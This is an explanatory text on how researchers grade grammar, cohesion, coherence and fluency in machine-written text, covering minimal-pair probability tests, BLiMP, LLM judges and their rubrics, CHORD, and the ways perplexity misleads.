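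A researcher can also count errors. The ungrammatical library passage has five errors in 36 words, or about 14 per 100 words. Anyone can check that figure error by error, unlike a bare grade such as those in TinyStories. But a count depends on what the writer meant. "A moons emerge" contains one error if the writer meant "The moons emerge" and two if the writer meant "A moon emerges".

### A minimal pair, worked through

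The remaining method compares the probabilities of a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but that product is so small that researchers add the logarithms instead:

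log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

With invented but plausible values (natural logarithms), the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Craig | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| explored | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| that | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| grocery | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| store / stores | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| full stop | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| Total | −31.3 | −34.3 |

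The grammatical sentence has the higher total, so the model passes. The difference of 3.0 means the model assigns this sentence about 20 times the probability of the ungrammatical one (*e*³ ≈ 20). The first four rows are identical and cancel out, so the result isn't affected by Craig being an uncommon name or by how seldom people explore grocery stores.

Some researchers compare the average per token instead of the total. Here both sentences have six tokens, so both methods give the same result. If the model had split "stores" into two tokens without changing the total, the ungrammatical sentence would average −4.9 and the grammatical one −5.2, and the model would fail.

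The Craig sentences come from *BLiMP: The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs for English* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar. A program generates the sentences by filling linguists' templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000. To check the labels, the researchers asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in each of five pairs per set. The majority choice matched the label 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall, with 99.6% on matching words like "themselves" to their subjects and 70.6% on restrictions on forming questions and similar structures.

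*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues concede that odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" occur, but point out that both sentences in a pair are then equally odd. This answers the objection about meaning but not the one about variety, so a high BLiMP score is weak evidence that a model can find errors in long, ordinary sentences.

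### What probability can reveal

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues worked out why comparing a pair should work when a single probability does not. In their model, a writer has a message in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, but occasionally makes an error. The probability of a sentence then depends on both the message and the error. For the two sentences of a minimal pair, their derivation gives approximately:

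log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(message) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the small probability of an error, and A is a correction assumed constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the penalty for the error.

The subtraction fails if the messages differ. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a model may assign a higher probability to the second because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". That would not be evidence that the model lacks the rule.

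The theory makes three predictions, which Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs:

1. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. They did, strongly, in both languages. The link generally weakened as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning.
2. A bigger gap in probability should go with a bigger gap in human acceptability ratings. It did in both languages. The link weakened for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly in Chinese, where there were only 213 pairs.
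3. Probability should do a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that are not in pairs. The researchers pooled the sentences and tried five formulas, including the total, the average per token, and a version that also corrects for how common each word is. None reached an AUC above 0.75. This statistic is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

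The same models chose correctly on about 80% of matched pairs. That is not far above the better formulas' 0.75, so those formulas recovered much of the benefit of matching. They would still put one random pair in four in the wrong order, and a researcher could not use them to set a cutoff below which a sentence counts as ungrammatical.

Critics of minimal pairs, including Evelina Leivada, object that people can judge a sentence without a comparison, so a model that needs one must lack something people have. Hu and colleagues reply that the overlap in probability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences follows from what probability measures, and would occur even in a model that had learned the rules. Their argument defends minimal pairs as a test of what a model has learned, but it doesn't support grading a single text by its probability, since that text has no matched partner.

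### Explaining the rule first

An LLM judge needs more than knowledge of the language, because it has to answer a question about grammar. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" might write perfectly and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. *Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem, in which models can explain a rule but fail to apply it.

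One example is the pair "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". The word "ever" needs a word such as "only" or "not" in the right position, which it has in the first sentence but not the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, judged both grammatical and chose the ungrammatical one as clearer. The paraphrase had kept the meaning but lost the word order that the rule depends on.

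Scheinberg and colleagues showed the model both sentences at once, partly to direct its attention to the difference and partly because they had seen a bias toward answering "yes" in early tests with single sentences. They ran each comparison three times, with the grammatical sentence first, then second, then in a random position, and averaged the results. Before some comparisons, they also gave the model an explanation of the relevant rule, about 250 words long and written for beginners by another model. The explanations contained no full example sentences, so the model could not simply match patterns.

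The English test used the kinds of BLiMP pair that GPT-4o had found hardest. These are the percentages correct, with explanations by OpenAI's o1 model; guessing would give 50%:

| Model | No help | Step-by-step reasoning | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 72.5 | 78.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 61.2 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8 | 80.3 | 92.2 | 95.2 |

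The explanation alone helped the two stronger models most. In English, it widened the average gap between large and small models from 12.9 to 17.4 percentage points. Only combining the explanation with step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap, to 9.4 points. Across English, Chinese and Russian together, the combination cut the gap from 13.0 to 5.8 points.

The content of the explanation mattered. With an explanation of an unrelated rule, GPT-4o scored 75.8%, slightly below its score with no help. A poorly worded explanation could also lower scores. On pairs about omitted words, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored 92.0% with o1's explanation but 59.3% with one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

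In the condition most relevant to grading, the model received all the explanations together, like a grammar textbook, and had to find the right one. GPT-4o scored 77.8%, no better than with no help. A grader doesn't know in advance which rules a summary breaks, so the large gains in the table would be hard to reproduce. A long list of rules in the rubric may add little.

### LLMs as checkers of a grammar test

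Newer models do much better on BLiMP. In a test published in November 2026, Tang and Qu examined whether LLMs could replace the people who check the benchmark's labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna voted on 348 pairs sampled from the whole benchmark, and their majority chose the intended sentence in 98.3% of them. The remaining 1.7% is a smaller share of the labels than people had rejected.

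Tang and Qu needed data that included every person's answer. About 20 people had judged each of the 348 English pairs, and 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Tang and Qu counted a label as rejected if no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English pairs and 112 French ones. Each model then judged every pair in two ways, by choosing the better sentence and by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5. In the rating test, a model rejected a label if it did not rate the intended sentence higher.

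To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu repeatedly set aside one, three or five of the human judges and used the rest as the standard. The table shows how often each checker agreed with the majority of that group, and what share of the rejected labels it caught.

| Checker | English: agreement | English: caught | French: agreement | French: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 86% | 50% |
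| Five people | 93% | 44% | 93% | 49% |
| One LLM, choosing | 94–95% | 9–20% | 90–91% | 38–46% |
| One LLM, rating | 81–90% | 38–52% | 74–79% | 68–75% |

In English, the LLMs that chose between sentences agreed with the majority slightly more often than five people did, but they missed at least four in five of the bad labels. Both results are possible because bad labels are rare. A checker that approved every label would agree with people on about 94.5% of the English pairs and catch none of the bad ones.

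Ratings caught more bad labels but raised many false alarms, rejecting 5% to 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of the people supported. On a measure that balances missed bad labels against false alarms, the best LLM method did better than one person but worse than three in both languages. The English comparison is uncertain because it is based on 19 rejected labels, and the margin of error for the gap between the best LLM method and three people includes zero.

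Tang and Qu then examined how deleting every pair an LLM rejects would affect a benchmark. They used Gemini's ratings as the filter and compared the scores of ten smaller open models, using only pairs whose labels people supported. The models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs Gemini rejected than on those it accepted. With the other LLM checkers, the gap was 18 to 32 points.

Deleting those pairs therefore raises scores. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and a filter removes ten pairs, five of which the model got right. Its score rises to 75 out of 90, or 83%, although its grammar has not improved. In the study, filtering with Gemini raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

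This is likely because the checker and the models under test learned from similar text and so treat the same sentences as unnatural, though the study does not test this directly. Ordinary difficulty also explains part of the effect, since pairs that one person rejected were 13.7 points harder for the models, and pairs that three people rejected were 21.7 points harder. Gemini's ratings gave about the same gap as three people. The gap was larger than with three people when LLMs chose between the sentences, though for one of the three LLMs the difference could be due to chance.

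The filters also removed different pairs. Filtering by Gemini's ratings removed 426 French pairs, only 85 of which people had rejected, and kept 27 that people had rejected. All ten models scored higher on the French pairs filtered by Gemini than on those filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average. On the English pairs, the average was the same with either filter. In a later test on 756 Dutch pairs, with the method fixed in advance, the rejected pairs were again harder, by 13.4 points, but filtering raised scores by only 1.6 points more than random removal did. No filter changed the ranking of the models much, so the main danger is overestimating how well they all know grammar. Tang and Qu recommend having people review the pairs an LLM rejects instead of deleting them.

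### A grammar judge in use

Outside benchmarks, researchers often use a grammar judge to detect much cruder failures. In unlearning, for example, they train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as hazardous biology. The model can avoid giving a forgotten answer by writing gibberish, and *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) argues that this should not count as success. Its judge therefore scores naturalness separately from how far the response departs from the forgotten answer.

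Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used a pairwise judge for the same purpose. Their unlearning method pushes a model's internal activations on the material it should forget, either in a random direction or in one associated with a concept such as truthfulness. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct read two models' responses and chose the more grammatical one or declared a tie. The concept direction often produced more grammatical text than the random one on the hazardous topics to be forgotten, but it produced less grammatical text on general knowledge questions. The researchers suspect this is because the concept overlaps with knowledge the model should keep.

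The prompt describes a grammatically correct response as valid, meaningful text in natural language. Its examples of incorrect text include symbols, repeated punctuation, random characters and nonsense, but not wrong verb forms. A judge that followed this definition literally could declare a tie between the original library passage and the version with five grammatical errors. The win rates are good evidence of which model produces less gibberish, but not of which makes fewer errors in agreement or word order.

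The prompt also contains contradictory instructions about the order of the answer. The verdict is supposed to follow the explanation, but the prescribed format puts the verdict first, so the explanation cannot influence it. Dang and colleagues also tell the judge to avoid position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first, but this instruction does not show whether the judge complied.

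*Improving Few-Step Language Flows with Untied Self-Conditioning* (2026) describes a more careful design for comparing two text generators. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged 4,096 pairs of texts in both orders, making 8,192 judgements. Before giving an overall verdict, it scored grammatical fluency separately from degeneration, the breakdown of text into repetition or nonsense. The separate scores let a researcher distinguish a text with errors in grammatical agreement from one that is barely language.

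### Whose grammar is the standard?

All these methods assume a particular variety of a language. BLiMP describes its English as mainstream American, and the people who checked it were native speakers living in the United States. Some of its contrasts do not exist in every English dialect, so a judge that matches BLiMP's labels perfectly could still mark down sentences that are correct in the writer's dialect.

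The Quebec French pairs show how hard it is to settle on one standard. One pair differs only in whether the verb after "la majorité des amis de Pierre" ("most of Pierre's friends") is singular or plural. The benchmark labels the plural as correct, but half of the 12 native speakers chose the singular, and Tang and Qu think both forms are probably in use. None of the LLM checkers rejected the label. A judge using the same standard would mark the singular as an error, even though many speakers accept it.

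In another pair, one sentence calls a painter's materials "matériaux" and the other calls them "médiums". Eleven of the 12 speakers preferred "matériaux", the intended word. All the LLM checkers rejected the label, and eight of the ten smaller models assigned a higher probability to the sentence with "médiums". The sentences differ in vocabulary more than grammar, and the speakers had to choose the one they found well written, so their answers may also reflect style. But the prompts told the LLMs to answer as native speakers of Quebec French. Naming a variety in the prompt makes the intended standard clear, but researchers still need speakers of that variety to check whether the judge applies it.

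## Grading cohesion and coherence

Most grammar rules apply inside a single sentence, whereas cohesion depends on the links between sentences. The linguists M. A. K. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan described five kinds of link in *Cohesion in English* (1976), and each can break in its own way:

- Reference: a word such as "she" or "it" points to something else in the text. "The plumber found the leak. She fixed it in an hour" works. In "The plumber phoned the librarian. She fixed it in an hour", "she" could be either person and "it" could be anything.
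- Substitution: a word such as "one" stands in for a noun. "The old boiler failed. The library bought a new one" works. "The heating failed. The library bought a new one" does not, because nobody buys "a new heating".
- Ellipsis: the writer leaves out words that the reader can supply. "The first floor has twelve desks. The second has twenty" works. After "The building has twelve desks. The second has twenty", a reader has to ask, "The second what?"
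- Conjunction: a connective names the relation between two statements. "Workers found asbestos. As a result, the repairs took longer" works. "Workers found asbestos. For example, the repairs took longer" does not.
- Lexical repetition: a later sentence repeats a word or uses a related one. "The library ordered forty chairs. The chairs arrive on Monday" works. If the second sentence is "The stools arrive on Monday", it is unclear whether the stools are the chairs.

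A text full of working links can still be incoherent, like the earlier one about the school play. It can even contradict itself:

> The library has no second floor. Its second floor is popular with students, who study there every evening. In the evening, however, the library is closed.

"Its", "who" and "there" all have clear referents, and each sentence repeats words from the one before, but the text contradicts itself twice. By contrast, the earlier example "A pipe burst on Tuesday night. Temperatures had fallen to minus ten" makes sense without any pronouns or connectives. A cohesion rubric therefore needs a rule on whether a missing link counts as a fault. The pipe example deserves full marks if the judge only checks that existing links are correct, but fewer if the judge expects connectives.

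### Why these faults are harder to find

A grader can check subject-verb agreement by looking only at the subject and the verb, but to check a connective, a grader has to work out how the two statements are related and whether the connective fits. In "Workers found asbestos. For example, the repairs took longer", both sentences are grammatical, but "for example" is wrong because the second sentence describes a result of the first.

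The fault also has no single location, because an editor could fix it by deleting "for example", replacing it with "as a result", or adding a sentence about the problems asbestos causes, which the slow repairs would then illustrate. Two graders might agree that the text is faulty but mark different words or count different numbers of errors. In a contradiction, the two conflicting sentences may be several paragraphs apart.

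There is some evidence that LLM judges are less stable on coherence than on surface features. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) compared a judge's rankings for machine-generated dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The coherence rankings in one language had near-zero or negative correlations with those in another. The average coherence scores in English were too similar for a useful comparison, all between about 2.98 and 3.00, close to the maximum.

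The study attributes the result to the judge because the generation settings were the same in every language and the dialogues scored similarly on automatic metrics. But those metrics may miss problems with coherence, so real differences between the dialogues could explain part of the result.

### Older measures and the shuffling test

Before LLM judges, programs measured cohesion by counting. The entity grid, which Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata described in a 2008 article, is a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing the text mentions. Each cell records whether the sentence uses that person or thing as its subject, its object, in some other role or not at all. The program counts how often each change, such as subject to object, occurs from one sentence to the next, and a trained model learns which patterns are typical of well-ordered texts. Coh-Metrix,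 a tool that Arthur Graesser, Danielle McNamara and colleagues introduced in 2004, reports many figures, including the number of connectives per 1,000 words and how often neighbouring sentences share a noun. The contradictory text about the second floor would probably score well on such counts, because "library", "second floor" and "evening" all recur.

Researchers usually test such measures by shuffling the sentences of a well-written text and checking whether the original scores higher. They don't need human ratings, because they already know which version is the original. Each text also provides many shuffled versions to test, since five sentences can be put in 5! − 1 = 119 orders other than the original.

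The assumption that every new order is worse is not quite safe. Here is the library passage with its last sentence moved to the front:

> The building will reopen on Monday with a larger reading room. The library closed in March after a pipe burst on the second floor. Repairs took longer than planned because workers found asbestos in the ceiling.

A journalist might prefer this order because it puts the news first. A measure can also pass the test by learning a shortcut, such as giving a low score to any text that opens with a pronoun. Even so, LLM judges do not always pass. For example, swapping sentences had little effect on GPT-3.5's scores.

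Shuffling sentences changes only their order, so it can't show whether a measure would detect a contradiction in a correctly ordered text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, point out that work on coherence has focused more on shuffled sentences and stray sentences from other documents than on contradictions and reversed causes.

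### CHORD and the limits of word counts

Their own measure, CHORD, uses a language model's internal activations instead of its answers. It compares two whole collections of texts, one under test and one written by people, so it does not grade single texts. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher puts each passage into a prompt that ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:".
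2. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, processes the prompt, and the researcher records its hidden state at the last token. This is a list of 5,120 numbers from a layer near the model's output.
3. The researcher does the same for the human-written passages.
4. A formula measures how far apart the two collections of hidden states are.

The formula first gives every pair of passages a similarity between 0 and 1:

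similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two hidden states, and σ is a fixed scale, set to the typical distance between human passages. The distance between the collections is then:

average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, and the collections are indistinguishable. If the average between them falls to 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4.

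A measure based only on word counts cannot detect shuffling, because moving a sentence doesn't change the counts. In the library passage, "pipe" occurs once whatever the order. Hidden states can differ because the model reads the tokens in sequence. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by running the same distance formula on both. Shuffling had almost no effect on the word-count results, however many sentences they moved, but its effect on the hidden-state results grew with the share of sentences moved.

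They then tried nine kinds of damage on 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit. As a control, they paraphrased sentences in the same passages without changing the meaning, which should not affect a good measure of coherence.

They also tested two LLM judges built on the same Qwen model. One, the direct judge, rated each passage from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, discourse flow and overall quality, and gave the number before its explanation. The other, a version of G-Eval, used the SummEval coherence rubric and computed an expected score from 1 to 5. For both judges, the researchers compared the average score of the damaged passages with the average for human passages.

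To put all the methods on one scale, they compared sets of undamaged human passages with each other 200 times. The figures below are for the heaviest damage of each kind and show how many standard deviations each result lies above the average of those comparisons.

| Change to the passages | Word entropy | GPT-2 perplexity | Direct judge | G-Eval | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
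| Reversed cause | −0.1 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction | 0.6 | 1.1 | 16.2 | 9.9 | 84.3 |
| Topic drift | 0.0 | 1.8 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| Broken transition | 6.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 33.9 | 331 |
| Shuffled sentences | 0.0 | 7.4 | 28.1 | 41.4 | 358 |

Word entropy, which measures the variety of words in a collection, did not detect shuffling. Perplexity did, but it changed no more for contradictions than for paraphrases. Both judges detected all nine kinds of damage, including the four not shown in the table.

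G-Eval responded more to shuffling and broken transitions, while the direct judge responded more to contradictions and reversed causes. The prompts may explain this difference, since the SummEval rubric is about how a text builds from sentence to sentence and the direct prompt mentions logical consistency.

CHORD's figures are much larger, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that hidden states separate damaged from undamaged collections better than ratings do. But although CHORD is more sensitive, it also responded to harmless paraphrases (6.0), while the judges' responses to them (0.3 and 0.6) were within normal variation. CHORD's response to contradictions was about 14 times its response to paraphrases, compared with about 54 times for the direct judge, although the judge's ratio is imprecise because its denominator is so small.

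The rows of the table also differ in severity. The heaviest shuffling could move every sentence in a passage, while the heaviest contradiction edit changed three sentences. Faults of logic were still harder to detect than faults of order with the lightest damage, where CHORD scored 67.1 for shuffling, 28.1 for one contradictory sentence and 6.5 for one reversed cause. It could not reliably distinguish the reversed cause from a paraphrase.

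The judges' success is only mildly reassuring for someone grading a single summary, because an average over hundreds of passages can fall clearly even when the judge scores many of them incorrectly.

The researchers ran two further experiments on what CHORD's prompt elicits from the model. When they replaced the prompt's wording about coherence with wording about grammatical correctness, the method still responded strongly to shuffled and mixed-up text but much less to contradictions and broken transitions. When they let the model complete the original prompt, it produced the word "incoherent" more often for damaged passages but tended to continue with "incoherent or coherent", so its words did not clearly express information that its hidden state contained.

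### Stories that contradict themselves

In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in single texts. They used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 from psychological research on reading and seven they wrote with Claude and revised with psychologists' advice. The stories in each pair differ in only one passage. In one incoherent story, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. In another, Tim dresses in old faded jeans for a formal restaurant. The coherent versions contain the same sentences about the cheeseburger and the jeans, but nothing earlier conflicts with them.

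The researchers tested six open models in three ways. They measured the perplexity of the critical sentence, which should be higher when the sentence contradicts the story. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the incoherent version from the model's hidden state, and tested it on unseen story pairs. Finally, they asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt.

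The first three columns of figures are percentages correct, for which guessing would give 50%. The last two are average ratings.

| Model | Perplexity | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at end of story | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 67 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88 | 94 | 82 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 80 | 68 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
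| Qwen2.5 72B | 83 | 96 | 82 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85 | 85 | 60 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 | 84 | 63 | 6.17 | 5.00 |

A probe could identify the incoherent version of a story from Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states at the critical sentence 80% of the time, yet the model's average ratings of the two versions differed by only 0.02 points. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings separated the versions best, but its average for stories with a flat contradiction was still above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Asking about coherence as a true-or-false question did not help.

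The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, but this did not reliably solve the problem. Qwen3 8B sometimes flagged harmless details. In one story, it described a man's extra workouts before and after his walks as "a bit odd".

However, the comparison favours the internal measures, because the researchers knew which sentence was critical, measured there, and trained the probe on labelled examples. A model asked for a rating had to find the contradiction without help. The probe did much worse at the end of the story, where the model has to give its rating, possibly because the information had faded by then. De Langis and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may have detected surprise instead of incoherence. A good judge should not penalize a plot twist for being surprising.

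One of their three basic prompts was also confusing because it asked for the quality of the story on a scale from "poor coherence" to "high coherence", so some of the ratings may reflect general quality. All six models date from 2024 or 2025. The newer Qwen model in the CHORD study did lower its average ratings for contradictory passages, but that study used different texts and did not report how often the model rated individual passages correctly.

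People seem to notice such contradictions quickly. In earlier experiments with some of the same stories, readers detected a conflict with something much earlier in the text as soon as they reached the contradiction, even when the neighbouring sentences fit together.

De Langis and colleagues also found that the models' perplexity and hidden states responded more strongly to events that clash with a setting, such as the jeans in the restaurant, than to behaviour that clashes with a character's traits, such as the vegetarian's cheeseburger. They suspect that the models rely on general knowledge of the world, which includes dress codes but not Mary's diet.

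They found no such difference in people, who took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the critical sentence in the first kind of story and 1,914 in the second. But these averages combine the coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't measure how much each kind of contradiction slowed readers down. The human data also contain no coherence ratings to compare with the models' ratings.

People do miss some broken links, and language models show a similar weakness. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied what psychologists call coherence illusions, using short Dutch texts. In one, Megan takes fruit from a bowl at her hotel. She eats a pear but not an apple, and the next day she "again" eats an apple. "Again" is wrong, because Megan had not eaten an apple before. But the text has already mentioned an apple, and eye-tracking experiments show that this makes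 the later "apple" easier to read. The researchers measured the word's surprisal in ten models:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

Surprisal rises by 1 each time the probability halves. In all ten models, surprisal was lower when the text had mentioned the uneaten apple than when it had mentioned only pears, although both versions are equally incoherent. The illusion was partial, since surprisal was lower still when Megan had eaten an apple.

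Takmaz and colleagues did not ask any model to rate a text, so their results apply most directly to measures based on probability. The results do suggest a useful way to test LLM judges by breaking a cohesive link while keeping a matching word nearby. A judge that relies mainly on repeated words would miss the fault.

### One score for both

Many rubrics do not try to separate cohesion from coherence. One example is POLLUX, a benchmark for testing language models in Russian, which Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Eye of Judgement*. Human experts and LLM judges score each answer on up to dozens of criteria, and one of these is "cohesion and coherence", on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. Its definition depends on the kind of text or task:

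- In literature, the main concern is unexplained contradictions, such as a character who changes name or a sudden change of season. A text with one or two logical flaws can still get 1.
- In journalism, the criterion covers clear wording, a consistent account of events and connections between the parts of the text.
- In science and law, it covers the order of the argument, the transitions between sections and the absence of contradictions.
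- In role-play, it covers whether the reply fits the conversation and avoids contradicting itself.
- For tasks such as fact checking and writing instructions, it covers only whether the model reasons logically and draws correct conclusions.

None of these definitions mentions pronouns or connectives, so despite its name the score mostly measures coherence. An average over all the texts would also combine different qualities, since a 1 may mean that a character changed names in a short story but means a minor error of reasoning in a fact check.

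Five of the benchmark's designers compared all 231 pairs among 22 candidate criteria and merged any pair that at least three of them considered correlated, which left 13 basic criteria. The designers chose a three-point scale because inadequate, acceptable and excellent are easy to tell apart. They expected the number of criteria to capture finer distinctions, which works only if each important distinction has its own criterion.

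A merged score, like an overall grade, doesn't show which repair a text needs. Under the science and law rubric, a report with sound reasoning but awkward transitions gets a 1, and so does one with smooth transitions but occasional inconsistencies. An editor could improve the first without knowing the subject, while the second needs someone who can check the argument. The score could also stay the same if a new version of a model wrote better transitions but contradicted itself more often.

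Separate scores for cohesion and coherence are useful only if the grader can tell the two apart. Where raters cannot do so reliably, a researcher can keep a single score and have the judge quote the conflicting sentences or the failed link, so that someone can check the fault and see which kind it is.

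## Grading fluency

Some disfluent text is awkward but clear, like the stilted version of the library passage, while some machine-written text is barely language. Many recent fluency rubrics come from research on steering, where pushing a model too strongly towards a concept often produces text of the second kind.

### What the judge looks at and what it ignores

Several steering studies have adapted the fluency prompt from AxBench. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that scores a "sentence fragment" from 0 to 2. A 0 is for highly unnatural text, such as incomprehensible or repetitive writing, a 1 is for text with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and a 2 is for text that is almost perfect. The judge must ignore completeness, relevance, informativeness and coherence with any broader context. Cowley and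 colleagues also used adapted AxBench rubrics in November 2026.

On this scale, the ungrammatical library passage and the stilted one would probably both get 1, the first for its errors and the second for its phrasing. The score for the passage with broken links is harder to predict, because the prompt encourages the judge to note awkward transitions, but the instruction about broader context could lead the judge to ignore them.

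Other rubrics explicitly include coherence. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ask their judge to rate "fluency and coherence" together, also from 0 to 2. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a benchmark for steering methods, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a scale from 0 to 4 for linguistic quality, coherence and readability. The wider scale allows finer distinctions, but a text can lose points for faulty logic as well as for bad phrasing.

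The most detailed of these rubrics comes from *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, May 2026), which had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare two texts at a time. The judge writes a short assessment of each text, scores both from 1 to 5 and then names the more fluent one or declares a tie. The scores depend on how much the problems impede reading, regardless of their number or kind. A 3 means that in places the reader has to slow down or re-read, or loses the thread. A few slips that a reader can pass over should usually lower the score by only one point, so the ungrammatical library passage might get a 4 despite its five errors.

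The same rubric has a long list of things to ignore:

- relevance to the user's request;
- factual truth, since a false sentence can read smoothly;
- length, depth, creativity and persuasiveness;
- informal wording and technical density;
- headings, lists and other well-formed formatting;
- whether the text sounds human-written.

Clean formatting doesn't affect the score, but stray symbols and visible formatting codes lower it because they interrupt reading. The exclusion for style is harder to apply because unnatural phrasing should lower the score while formality should not, and the stilted library passage is arguably both formal and unnatural. A judge that treated it as merely formal could give it a 5.

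| | Macocco and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0–2 | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| Lowest score | Highly unnatural, incomprehensible or repetitive | Substantially incoherent, ungrammatical or hard to understand | Very hard to read at all |
| Highest score | Fluent and almost perfect | Fluent, coherent, grammatical and natural | Nothing makes the reader pause |
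| Links between sentences | Mentioned only as awkward transitions | Part of coherence | Part of flow |
| Cut-off ending | Disregard completeness | No instruction | No penalty for the ending alone |

### Text cut off at a length limit

The last row of the table matters because researchers usually cap the length of the texts they grade. Macocco and colleagues stopped each text after 100 tokens and Zeng and colleagues after 96. With a low enough cap, the library passage might end like this:

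> The library closed in March after a pipe burst on the second floor. Repairs took longer than planned because workers found

The second sentence is ungrammatical as written, because "found" has no object. But the researcher's setting caused that fault, and the model might have finished the sentence correctly.

If the judge deducts a point for such endings, the fluency score partly measures length. A system that writes longer answers will lose points however well it writes, because it reaches the limit more often. Steering alone can create this difference in length. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, steering a model towards the concept of low image resolution made its texts shorter.

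Macocco and colleagues deal with the problem by calling the text a fragment and telling the judge to ignore completeness. Anand and colleagues are more explicit. They tell the judge to consider only the visible text, not to guess what would have followed, and not to penalize an abrupt ending by itself. Text that was garbled before the cut still gets a low score.

Zeng and colleagues gave their judge no such instruction. But they asked the models for only two or three sentences, and many answers may therefore have ended before the length limit. They also reported fluency as a fraction of the unsteered model's fluency, which cancels the penalty only if steered and unsteered texts reach the limit equally often.

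### Why perplexity misleads

Before they had LLM judges, researchers on steering often checked fluency with perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Repetition can make perplexity misleading, because a repeated phrase is very easy to predict. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The library reopened." the probabilities 0.05, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.4. The perplexity is about 22.4. Now suppose the text repeats that sentence so that it appears five times, and the model gives every token after the first copy a probability of 0.9. The perplexity over all 20 tokens falls to about 2.0, so the useless repetitive text scores far better than the single sentence.

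Macocco and colleagues give real examples, with perplexities from the language model OLMo2-13B:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| A loop of "carrots are carrot" | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about the population of London | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The loop scores best. A well-formed question scores worst, because it is unexpected for a carrot to have a sound and because a short text gives the model few earlier words to base its predictions on. The fairy tale scores worse than the plain sentences about vitamins because its vocabulary and structure are less predictable.

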